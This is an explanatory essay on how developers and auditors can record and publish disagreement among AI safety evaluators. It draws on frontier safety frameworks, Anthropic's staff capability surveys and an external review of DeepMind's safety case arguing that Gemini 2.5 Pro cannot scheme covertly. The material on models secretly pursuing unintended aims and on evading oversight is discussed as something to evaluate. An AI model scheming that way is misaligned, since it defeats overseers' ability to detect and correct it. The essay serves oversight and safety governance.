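# Recording and auditing dissent among AI safety evaluators

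## What dissent means in a safety evaluation and where it arises

Companies that build advanced AI models, called developers here, test the models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The people who run these tests or review the developer's safety claims are evaluators, either staff evaluators employed by the developer or outside evaluators. They often disagree with each other and with the developer. Dissent means a reasoned disagreement by someone involved in an evaluation with its method, its conclusion, the decision based on it, or what the developer discloses about it. Recording dissent means writing down the objection, its grounds and the reply, in an internal file or a published report. Auditing dissent means having someone outside the dispute check whether that record is honest and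 complete.

### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Twelve companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering risk governance and other subjects. New legislation increasingly makes these voluntary policies part of companies' reporting duties, so a dispute over whether a company followed its own framework may not stay private. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists "accountability", meaning internal and external mechanisms for making sure the company carries out its policy.

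Safety frameworks set thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, for each category of danger. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical if, without human help, it finds unknown security flaws and builds working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Evaluators must judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" system must be, so two competent people can apply the same threshold differently.

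Developers report the results in two main forms. A system card is released with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report is periodic and covers the developer's models and practices together. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's safety framework, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and has to explain in it whether the benefits of the models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, divides its case on misalignment (roughly, models acting on aims their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims, the first being that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The numbering makes it easier for an objector to say which claim is wrong, but the report is still not independent. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, risk reports add transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

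### From the test to the release

OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's own team develops or adopts the tests. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It then ran more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra*, on September 1, that the model did. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, but for a Critical model OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

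At OpenAI, advisers and executives stand between the testers and the release. The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The power to reject implies that advisers and executives will sometimes disagree. If the group writes its recommendation down, this disagreement should also be the easiest to audit, because an auditor can compare the recommendation with the decision. A single tester's doubt is harder to trace because the group may leave it out of its recommendation. OpenAI describes its internal governance and decision-making in more detail in a later section and an appendix.

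This description is based on version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, which still appears to be the published text. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's practice has already changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of November 18, says the company requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from internal use to outside customers. It also mentions new processes such as safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The post is vague about who oversees these reviews. It says determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so an evaluator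 who objects at the research stage cannot tell from that sentence whether the objection will reach the group.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. It has sections on accepting risk, input from external experts, and who is responsible for what. It does not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach.

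Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective July 8, 2026, sets out the steps for a risk report. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks for internal feedback, focused on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and will usually ask trusted outsiders too. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, who make a decision. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight duties under the policy.

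The critics' comments go to the board with the report, which is a real provision for disagreement, but they arrive after the decision has been made. The exception is a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the trust must approve the report.

Anthropic provides for disagreement most explicitly in its rules for outside reviewers. Reviewers are to state publicly whether they disagree with any key claim in the risk report, and why. They also assess the redactions (text removed from a report before others see it), including whether any redaction bears on their own disagreements. Anthropic commits to a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is redacted so heavily that an outsider could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Since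 April 2026, the trust can also request a review and approves the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026).

The provisions for staff evaluators are more limited. The risk report procedure does not require anyone to answer a comment in writing or to publish the internal feedback. Anthropic may use the feedback to improve the report, which is sensible, but an objection can then be lost in revision without any record of it. The procedure also applies to risk reports, not to each release. The policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant deployment decisions, but if a model ships between two reports and a staff evaluator disputes its system card, no matching step sends the evaluator's comments to the board.

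Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 on April 17. The framework calls for a safety case for critical capabilities. According to ConductAtlas's summary, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve that case before general release. Several bodies might fit this description. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, complemented by an AGI Futures Council with members from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that evaluates research, projects and collaborations.

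An objector would want to know which of these bodies makes the final decision on a given safety case, but the word "appropriate" does not specify one. Google describes what the launch forum approves and who sits on the council, but not how either treats a tester who thinks the approval is wrong. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is favorable to the update overall but criticizes its new governance section as thin, with continued reliance on internal judgment and limited external accountability.

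### Four objects of dissent

People who say they "disagree with the evaluation" may mean different things, and a reply that addresses one objection may not address another.

An evaluator may dissent over the measurement, objecting that the test was too weak to support its result. Much depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked the basic techniques of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, or best-of-N, in which testers take several answers and keep the best. Best-of-N can matter a lot. If a model succeeds on one try in ten, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A tester who counts single tries reports 10 percent, but an attacker who can recognise a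 good answer has a chance of success much closer to 65 percent. Anthropic said that it had disclosed the gaps in its internal report and judged the risk of substantial underestimation to be low. An evaluator could accept all of that but dispute that the risk was low, and the natural remedy would be to run the test again.

**The interpretation.** In November 2026, Anthropic made two statements about one of its thresholds that seem to conflict, and no new test run would settle the matter. The threshold concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic treats it as met if, among other possibilities, the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November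 10, it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a model and the second is about where the research is heading.

Two evaluators with identical data could still disagree about how to read a policy's wording. Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as "highly capable", and so can trigger the compulsory outside review, if the company concludes that "it" crosses the research threshold. This does not make clear whether a finding about the company's overall rate of progress counts. Anthropic had acknowledged a similar difficulty in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold but conceded that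 ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

An evaluator can agree with colleagues on every test score and threshold and still oppose a release because the remaining risk is too high for the benefit. An evaluator can also dissent from a decision to delay. OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anyone at OpenAI who thought the delay needless would have been a dissenter, and the record should include that view on the same terms. Executives can overrule objections of this kind without refuting them. A specialist in biological weapons knows more than the chief executive about what a model can do in a laboratory, but has no special authority on how much risk a new product is worth. A file that notes only "objection considered, release approved" doesn't show whether the executives thought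 the specialist was mistaken or accepted the warning and released the model anyway.

**The disclosure.** In this last case, the evaluator may object only to what the public gets to read, not to the tests or the release. On November 5, 2026, METR published a study of the pace of work inside Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews. It found that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to speed up as well. This is a serious argument, but someone who agrees with all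 of METR's conclusions could still object that readers now have to take them on trust. That objection is awkward to record, because fully explaining why a deleted passage matters may require revealing what was in it.

### What dissent is not

Dissent differs from whistleblowing in that it doesn't require wrongdoing. Whistleblowers report wrongdoing, typically a breach of law or of a binding policy, and in some circumstances the law protects them. Anthropic, for example, has a channel through which staff can report "potential noncompliance" with its safety policy, anonymously or under their own names. The company promises to investigate each report, document its findings and update the board every quarter. But an evaluator who thinks that everyone followed the policy and still got the answer wrong has no noncompliance to report. That evaluator is still dissenting, and this kind of dissent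 is probably more common than alleging a breach.

Leaking means passing confidential information to outsiders without authorisation. An evaluator can dissent while sharing information only with people already entitled to know it. An evaluator who finds every internal route closed has more reason to try an external one, but an auditor who asks for the dissent record is not asking for leaks.

The word "disagreement" can cause confusion because it also has a statistical use, referring to differences between the labels that paid graders give the same item. Suppose five graders judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, and four say no. An analyst may report 80 percent agreement or take the majority label, which is often reasonable when the odd vote is a slip or a matter of taste. But suppose the fifth grader explains that the scoring guide ignores a step at which the answer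 gives real help. Averaging the labels would discard this objection, even though it may apply to every item in the test and the size of the majority has no bearing on whether it is correct.

### What a single conclusion hides

Suppose nine advisers consider whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer publishes only that it has not. If the group decides by majority, that statement is consistent with a vote of nine to none or five to four. If executives can reject the group's advice, as they can at OpenAI, the statement is consistent with any vote, even one in which all nine advisers thought the model had crossed the threshold. The expertise of the dissenters matters as well as their number. An eight-to-one vote is less reassuring if the dissenter was the only virologist in the group.

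A published conclusion can hide disagreement among reviewers even when it includes a note of uncertainty. Ten reviewers might each put the chance that a model is below the threshold at 70 percent. In another group of ten, seven might be certain that it is below and three certain that it is above. The average is 70 percent in both groups, so a developer could truthfully write "probably below, though this is uncertain" about either. In the first group, everyone lacks evidence, and more testing is the obvious next step. In the second, three reviewers believe they know something that the other seven have missed or dismissed, and a reader would want to know what it is before anyone orders another test.

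## Collecting objections and writing them into the internal file

A group that wants to know what its minority has noticed has to ask each member separately before the group talks. After an hour of discussion, people tend to remember the arguments that won, and a tester who arrived with a doubt may no longer know how strong it was. A developer can complete the steps below in a few days before a release. They involve little paperwork, but it is important to do them in order and keep what each one produces.

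### From private judgment to decision

Each evaluator first works alone from the test results and the exact wording of the threshold, and writes down the probability that the model has crossed it, the facts that most influenced this number, and anything in the evidence that looks wrong. A number works better than a word because "unlikely" can mean 5 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. The notes go to a coordinator who did not write the evaluation report and is not responsible for the release date. The coordinator dates each note and shows it to nobody until all of them are in, because people in conformity experiments (described in a later section) shifted toward the majority view even when it was plainly wrong.

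The coordinator then circulates the estimates and reasons without names, and the group meets. Starting with the highest and lowest estimates makes sense, because the people who gave them either know something the others don't or have misread something. Evaluators may also find that they have been answering different questions, for example if one judged the model as it is today and another judged it with three more months of work on its tools.

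After the meeting, everyone writes a second judgment, again in private, with a sentence on what changed and why. The coordinator keeps both versions. From the final numbers alone, an auditor couldn't tell an evaluator who dropped from 40 percent to 15 after learning that a test was miscounted from one who dropped just as far because everyone else was at 10. The written reason is not proof, since a dissenter who gave in because they were tired can still write a plausible one, but an auditor can check it against the evidence.

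Some objections will remain after the second round. Someone who knows the subject answers each of them in writing, and the objector notes whether the answer is satisfactory. A named person then reads the objections and answers and makes the decision. If the file attributes the decision only to "the company", an auditor has nobody to question about it.

Anthropic already records some internal objections in writing. For Claude Opus 4.6, its testing teams wrote a capabilities report, and a separate group called Alignment Stress Testing wrote a critical review of it. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who decided which safeguards the model needed. Because Alignment Stress Testing wrote its own document, the testing teams could not quietly edit out its objections. But the review came from a group, and an individual tester's views could still be left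 out of the capabilities report.

The private rounds come from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s to combine expert forecasts on military questions. In its classic form, the experts never meet. A coordinator sends out a questionnaire, collects the answers, and returns a summary, usually the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. Experts who want to keep an answer outside that range have to give reasons. The coordinator passes on the reasons without names and asks again, repeating the process until the answers settle.

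The Delphi method protects a lone expert from pressure by the most vocal participants, but it was designed to produce one group answer. Only outliers have to explain their answers, so an expert can save effort by moving toward the median. A safety group that uses the method should therefore ask everyone for reasons, including people at the median, and report any disagreement that lasts. In a later variant, the policy Delphi, the coordinator looks for the strongest opposing arguments instead of agreement.

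### How Anthropic surveyed its staff

Anthropic began to rely on staff opinion in late 2025, when its automated tests for AI research ability stopped being informative. At the time, a model crossed the threshold if it could take over the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who worked only remotely. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule this out, so the company also asked the staff who used the model most whether it could do this. It did the same for the next two models in the table.

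| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who answered | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Question | Can it completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools? | Is it already such a replacement, or could it become one with three months of work on its tools? |
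| Answers on the worrying side | None, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Five at first | One "already", four at 50 percent |
| Follow-up | None reported | Direct messages to the five | None |
| Published result | None of the 18 | None of the 16 | All five answers |

Anthropic took the most care in its Opus 4.5 survey to ensure that participants had experience with the model. It recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, and participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, taking notes and keeping transcripts. Anthropic's rule was to treat the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3×.

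Under that rule, eight of the 18 participants could have said the model was able to replace a junior researcher, and the survey would still have counted toward ruling out that ability. The result on the productivity half of the rule depended on the choice of average. Participants reported a median improvement of 100 percent and a mean of 220 percent. If a 3× boost means three times the output, the median of 2× passed, but the mean of 3.2× would have failed. The median is a defensible choice, since one enthusiastic participant can raise the mean. But a few people reported gains far above the rest, and the summary does not explain what they were doing differently.

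Anthropic relied more on the February 2026 survey about Opus 4.6. It wrote that its main grounds for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold were qualitative impressions and the survey, and reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. A few lines later it added that some respondents thought the model could already do the job with sufficiently powerful tools, but did not say how many.

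Most of the detail comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared the questions and summaries of what happened afterwards. The lowest available answer to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five of the 16 participants chose a higher one. Anthropic messaged those five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be right, but it is the surveyor's interpretation of a colleague's view. METR judged the "none of the participants" wording inaccurate and proposed saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and the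 other fifteen put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up.

Even the corrected result is weak evidence, because all fifteen could have privately believed that the chance was 45 percent. METR recommended a larger sample and either an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage. It also criticised the framing, because the title named the safety level that the survey was meant to rule in or out, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the survey, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use.

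Asking for clarification is sensible when people may have misread a question, but Anthropic asked only the five respondents with worrying answers, so the count of worrying answers could fall but not rise. If one respondent in five misreads a question of this kind, in either direction, then about two of the eleven with reassuring answers probably misread it too, and nobody contacted them. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five hard, but it noted that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also pointed to the danger of groupthink and professional pressure, and noted that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal at first.

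In April 2026, Anthropic published participants' unrevised answers about Claude Mythos Preview. One of the 18 participants thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four saw a 50 percent chance of one after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic said it suspected a clarifying dialogue would lower these numbers, as it had the last time, but it had not held one.

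In the first round, five of 16 answers (31 percent) were worrying in the first system card and five of 18 (28 percent) in the second. A reader who compares the two cards, however, sees worrying answers rise from zero of 16 to five of 18. The questions and perhaps the people differed, so the comparison is rough, but the apparent rise is due more to the follow-up than to the models. This is a strong reason to report first and revised answers side by side.

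A dissent record needs reasons as well as raw numbers. Anthropic listed the weaknesses that participants reported, such as managing week-long ambiguous tasks, but did not explain why one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level worker. By then the threshold had also changed to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or the jump in the pace of AI progress described earlier, so a view about an entry-level job was only indirectly relevant. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on daily use of the model, which the Responsible Scaling Officer assessed by talking to employees and observing their work. It conceded that the basis for this judgment was hard to make clear to others. To its credit, the company identified who made the decision, but an outsider cannot tell which conversations supported the opposite conclusion.

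Better survey design can only help so much, because people judge their own productivity badly. After running its own trials, METR said it was skeptical of self-reported productivity gains. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had slowed them by 19 percent. Staff estimates are most useful when they come with an example that someone else can examine, and a survey form can include a space for one.

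### Seven estimates and an action line

An invented case illustrates the effect of averaging. A developer tests whether a model can take over a defended corporate network without human help. The model succeeds in four of 40 runs, below the threshold of one in five. Because the result could be due to chance or the test could be too weak, the developer asks seven evaluators for the probability that the model has in fact crossed the threshold. If their combined estimate is 15 percent or higher, the developer applies stronger safeguards.

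Evaluators A and B write 5 percent, C and D write 10, E writes 15, F writes 20 and G writes 60. Three standard ways of combining these numbers give different results. The median, the middle of the seven, is 10 percent. The mean is 125 ÷ 7, or 17.9 percent. Pooled odds, the third method, turns each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so G's 60 percent becomes 1.5 and A's 5 percent becomes about 0.053. It then multiplies the seven odds together, takes the seventh root, 0.156, and converts that back to a probability, 0.156 ÷ 1.156, or 13.5 percent.

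| Summary | All seven | Without G | Estimate from G that would bring the group to 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | None, however high |
| Mean | 17.9% | 10.8% | 40% |
| Pooled odds | 13.5% | 9.7% | About 78% |

Only the mean triggers the safeguards, so a developer that picks the summary after seeing the estimates is also picking the outcome. The written plan should therefore specify the summary before anyone is asked for an estimate. The median would be the same even if G were certain. The mean gives G a reason to exaggerate, since writing 99 percent instead of 60 raises it from 17.9 to 23.4 percent. Pooled odds are even more vulnerable to exaggeration, because the same change raises the result from 13.5 to 22.1 percent, past the action line. One colleague who writes 0 percent can also bring the pooled result to zero, because the odds are multiplied together. A plan that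 uses pooled odds therefore needs a rule against extreme answers.

As with the averages in the previous section, the decision-maker can't tell from any of the three figures that somebody wrote 60. A simple safeguard is a second rule that any estimate more than, say, three times the action line gets its own entry and written answer, whatever the group figure is.

Now suppose the group talks. G has read the logs of all 36 failed runs and found that 12 stopped only because they hit the test's two-hour limit. D points out that in three of these the model was stuck, repeating a command that had already failed. G accepts this and lowers its estimate to 50 percent. E reads the other nine logs, finds that the model was still making progress, and goes up from 15 to 25 percent. Two people have now changed their estimates for good reasons, one of them persuaded by the dissenter, but the estimates still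 sum to 125, so the mean is still 17.9 percent. The median is still 10 percent, and the estimate from pooled odds rises only from 13.5 to 13.9 percent.

### What goes into the dissent record

A dissent record should let someone who was not present understand and check the objection. G's record might look like this (the names and dates, like the case, are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 14, filed March 5 |
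| Objector | Evaluator G, network security specialist, the first to read all 36 failed runs |
| Claim in dispute | Draft system card: the model takes over fewer than one in five of the test networks |
| Object of dissent | Measurement |
| Estimates | 60 percent before discussion, 50 after |
| Reason for the change | D showed that the model was stuck in three of the 12 runs that hit the limit |
| Grounds | In the other nine, the model was still advancing when time ran out. Four more successes would make 8 of 40, which is one in five |
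| Evidence | Numbers of the nine logs, held in restricted storage |
| What would settle it | Repeat the nine runs with an eight-hour limit |
| Action requested | No release until the repeats finish |
| Answer | Head of cyber testing, March 6: two hours was in the written test plan, and testers should not change a limit after seeing results |
| Objector's response | March 6: not satisfied. The threshold does not mention two hours, and an attacker can pay for eight |
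| Decision | Chief safety officer, March 7: accepts the point about the limit, takes no view on the 50 percent. Repeat the nine runs before release |
| Later entries | March 10: three of the nine repeats succeed, making 7 of 40. G says this does not rule out one in five. March 11: the chief safety officer agrees and applies the stronger safeguards |

Several fields record information that a free-form memo usually omits. The first quotes the disputed claim word for word from the draft, so nobody can answer a slightly different objection. "What would settle it" separates doubts that evidence can resolve from those it cannot. If an objector writes "nothing would", the dispute is probably about how much risk is acceptable rather than about measurement, and the record should include that. The objector's response is recorded so that an answer to the objection is not mistaken for the objector's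 agreement. The decision field lists which part of the objection the chief safety officer accepted.

The later entries matter because G's objection changed. The original result, four successes in 40, looked fairly reassuring because a model with a true success rate of exactly one in five would score that low only about 8 percent of the time. Seven successes is still below one in five, but such a model would score seven or lower about 44 percent of the time. G was wrong to expect four more successes but right that the test could not support the claim. A file that ended with "7 of 40, below threshold, objection closed" would have omitted the second point.

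The case is easy for G because repeating nine runs takes a day. When the disputed evidence is a laboratory trial that took months, the decision-maker may have to decide without new data. The record then has to show clearly whether the decision-maker rejected the objection or accepted the risk.

### The rule for financial auditors

Financial auditors in the United States have had to keep records of this kind for two decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard on audit documentation, *AS 1215*, requires auditors to document any disagreement within the audit team, or with others the team consulted, about the final conclusion on a significant matter, and the basis on which the team resolved it. A team member who still disagrees "should document that disagreement". Under PCAOB standards, an auditor who departs from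 a "should" requirement has to show that another course met the same aim.

Besides disagreements, PCAOB rules require the file to include any information the auditor has identified that relates to a significant matter and contradicts the final conclusion, along with what the auditor did in response. So a doubt that everyone came to share and later dropped still belongs in the file. For an AI evaluator, this would cover the 12 runs that hit the time limit, even if G had never objected.

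The standard also requires the file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to tell what the team did, what it found, who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An oral explanation alone is not enough to fill a gap in the file. The team lists all significant findings in one completion document so that a reviewer can find them easily. When several offices or firms share the work, then before the audit report goes out, the lead office must obtain information on any significant finding that contradicts the conclusion. A developer that combines its own tests with those of outside evaluators is in much the same position as the lead office.

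Timing rules help protect the file from being cleaned up later. The auditor has 14 days after releasing the report to assemble the final file, down from 45 before an amendment described in the Federal Register (2024). The firm must keep the file for seven years. Once the file is complete, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds something must give the date, their name and the reason. The later entries in G's record follow this pattern.

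Two features would need changing for AI evaluation. First, the ban on deletion starts only once the file is complete, so a team can still delete papers for up to two weeks after publication. Auditors' separate duty to keep contradicting evidence helps, but a developer that writes its own rules could lock each dissent record when the objector files it. Second, the standard lets the team judge what counts as "significant". That works tolerably in accounting, where decades of practice have given the word some meaning. In AI testing, the person judging significance may be the one whose conclusion is being challenged, so the objector should be able to open a record without anyone's permission.

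AS 1215 is evidence that auditors, who work to tight deadlines for clients who would rather hear good news, can routinely write down their internal disagreements. It does not show how honestly they do so when nobody is checking. The standard does not bind AI developers, and a copy of it would not require them to publish anything.

### Defeaters in a safety case

A dissent record covers one objection, which can be attached to a safety case. A safety case breaks the conclusion that a system is safe enough into smaller claims, with evidence under each. A reviewer who doubts a step attaches a defeater to it, and the case's authors have to answer the doubt or openly accept that it remains. Some defeaters give a reason to think a claim is false. Others attack the claim's support by showing that the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. G's objection is of the second kind, because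 one would expect four successes in 40 from a weak model, but also from a strong model that ran out of time.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) is a published example from outside the company concerned. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and some situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are watching it. It also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other.

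Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They read it separately and noted their concerns before any group analysis, which was the private first round described above. Later, two of them went through every element of the argument. Each took one branch and then criticised the other's work, and they wrote the resulting defeaters onto a copy of the argument. An objection recorded this way is hard to dismiss with a general claim that the model is safe, because it is tied to a particular step.

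The most interesting defeaters concern the claim that severe harm requires stealth at the level of top humans. Barrett and colleagues answered it with two accidents in which a single change passed through ordinary controls without anyone being stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

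CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because it lost $460 million and the reviewers had defined severe harm as at least $1 billion in losses, a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties. Google DeepMind could also reply that an accident differs from sabotage, which a model would have to plan and carry out without anyone noticing. The reviewers would presumably answer that the controls didn't catch the bad change, whatever the motive behind it. Defeaters are meant for this kind of exchange, but the published file includes only one side of it. Contact with the company was limited to a clarification of the main claim at the start and a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

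Google DeepMind labelled its support for a related claim, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short argument by analogy. An objector here only needs to show that the evidence named in the case is missing, not that the claim is false.

Two findings bear on how to keep a dissent file. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as exploratory research. Nobody has to act on a defeater against a research paper, so the record needs to name the decision that depends on the claim. Two reviewers also tried to score the weight of each piece of evidence with a formal theory of confirmation. They found it useful to have to look at the evidence from several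 angles, but did not find the outputs directly useful. The same may well be true of the probabilities in the seven-evaluator case. Their main value is in prompting someone to ask why there is a 60 among the tens.

An answered defeater should stay visible. METR handled this well in its review of the Opus 4.6 survey. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one that took into account Anthropic's expected corrections to its wording. The updated version moves the complaint about the "none of the participants" wording from its list of open issues to an appendix, which keeps the complaint in full and gives the reason for removing it from the list. Later readers can see that there was an objection and that it led to a change.

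### Named and anonymous entries

A signed objection is more useful to the decision-maker, who can question the objector and see, for example, that they are the only network specialist in the group. Signing also lets the objector get credit if the objection proves right. AS 1215 does not allow anonymity, since the file must show who did the work.

The case for anonymity is that without it some objections will never reach the file. An evaluator who expects an entry to lose them a promotion can report 20 percent instead of 60, and no auditor will detect the change. But anonymity is hard to maintain in small groups. Anthropic evidently knew which five of its 16 respondents had given worrying answers, because it sent them messages. In a team of seven with one network specialist, everyone would know who wrote an unsigned note about log files. Removing the technical detail would protect G but make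 the objection useless.

The most workable arrangement is adapted from the Delphi method. Colleagues and managers see first-round judgments without names, while the coordinator knows who wrote each one and can relay questions and replies. If an objection survives the second round, the objector chooses whether to sign it. An unsigned entry states the objector's relevant expertise as precisely as is safe, and someone outside the objector's chain of command keeps the name so that an auditor can confirm that an evaluator with that expertise made the objection. The decision-maker and the person who writes the answer always sign, because they are exercising the company's authority and an auditor will most want to examine their reasons.

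### When dissent becomes evidence in court

Company lawyers have a serious objection to recording dissent in writing. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If a model later helps someone do damage, G's entry would show that the developer's own specialist had given it a specific written warning before release. That could turn a claim of carelessness into a claim that the company knew of the risk and released the model anyway. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise evaluators to raise concerns by phone.

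The advice to keep objections out of the file is less safe than it looks. Evaluators who disagree will leave evidence of it in chat messages and emails anyway, and a court can call those evaluators as witnesses. The messages tend to leave out who at the company considered the objection, what they checked, and why they thought the release was reasonable. A jury that sees only an evaluator's angry message and no reply may conclude that the company ignored the objection. A complete record can help the developer if it answered the objection well. The record will hurt the developer if the answer was bad, but it is hard to argue that the public should want otherwise.

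A developer can try to keep the file from plaintiffs by routing it through its lawyers, because American law protects confidential requests for legal advice. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, and a routine safety review is unlikely to qualify just because a lawyer received a copy. If the file did qualify, showing it to an outside auditor could forfeit the protection. The developer would therefore hesitate to share it, which would defeat the purpose of keeping it.

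Some of the risk comes from how people write. A plaintiff could easily quote "Management is ignoring an obvious danger", but an engineer can't test it. "Nine runs stopped at the time limit while still making progress" is a better objection and would be less inflammatory as evidence in court. The fields of the dissent record encourage the second kind of sentence. But if training puts too much emphasis on how objections would read in court, evaluators may start leaving out their real estimate of the danger.

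Auditing firms have to document their disagreements even though they face lawsuits over failed audits. This partly answers the objection that no business could operate while keeping such files. However, every firm that audits listed American companies works under the same rule, so none is at a disadvantage for keeping better records than its rivals. A single AI developer that adopted the practice voluntarily would create evidence against itself while its competitors did not. Its lawyers could approve of the procedure in principle and still reasonably prefer that a regulator impose it on all developers at once.

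## Stating disagreement in a published report

Outsiders read the system card or the risk report, but not the dissent record behind it. A developer can tell them about a disagreement by publishing a range of judgments, including a minority statement, inviting a separate outside review, or listing open questions. Readers learn something different from each of these, and an editor can weaken any of them without writing anything false.

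### A range of judgments

A report can state disagreement as a range. In the invented case, the seven evaluators put the chance that the model had crossed its threshold at anywhere from 5 to 50 percent after their discussion. Printing that range takes one line and identifies nobody, but the reader can't tell whether the 50 came from the person who read the logs or from someone who misread the question. A range is also easy to trim. The usual Delphi summary gives only the middle half of the estimates, which here runs from 5 to 25 percent and leaves out the dissenter. A report that says only "Our evaluators held a range of views" gives no estimates at all.

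American intelligence agencies published a more informative range of views in August 2021, in a summary on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint estimates, thought with low confidence that the first infection came from natural exposure. One agency thought with moderate confidence that it came from a laboratory incident, and analysts at three others could not settle on either explanation. Readers could see how many agencies held each view and how confident they were, but the summary did not name the agencies, so readers could not weigh their expertise.

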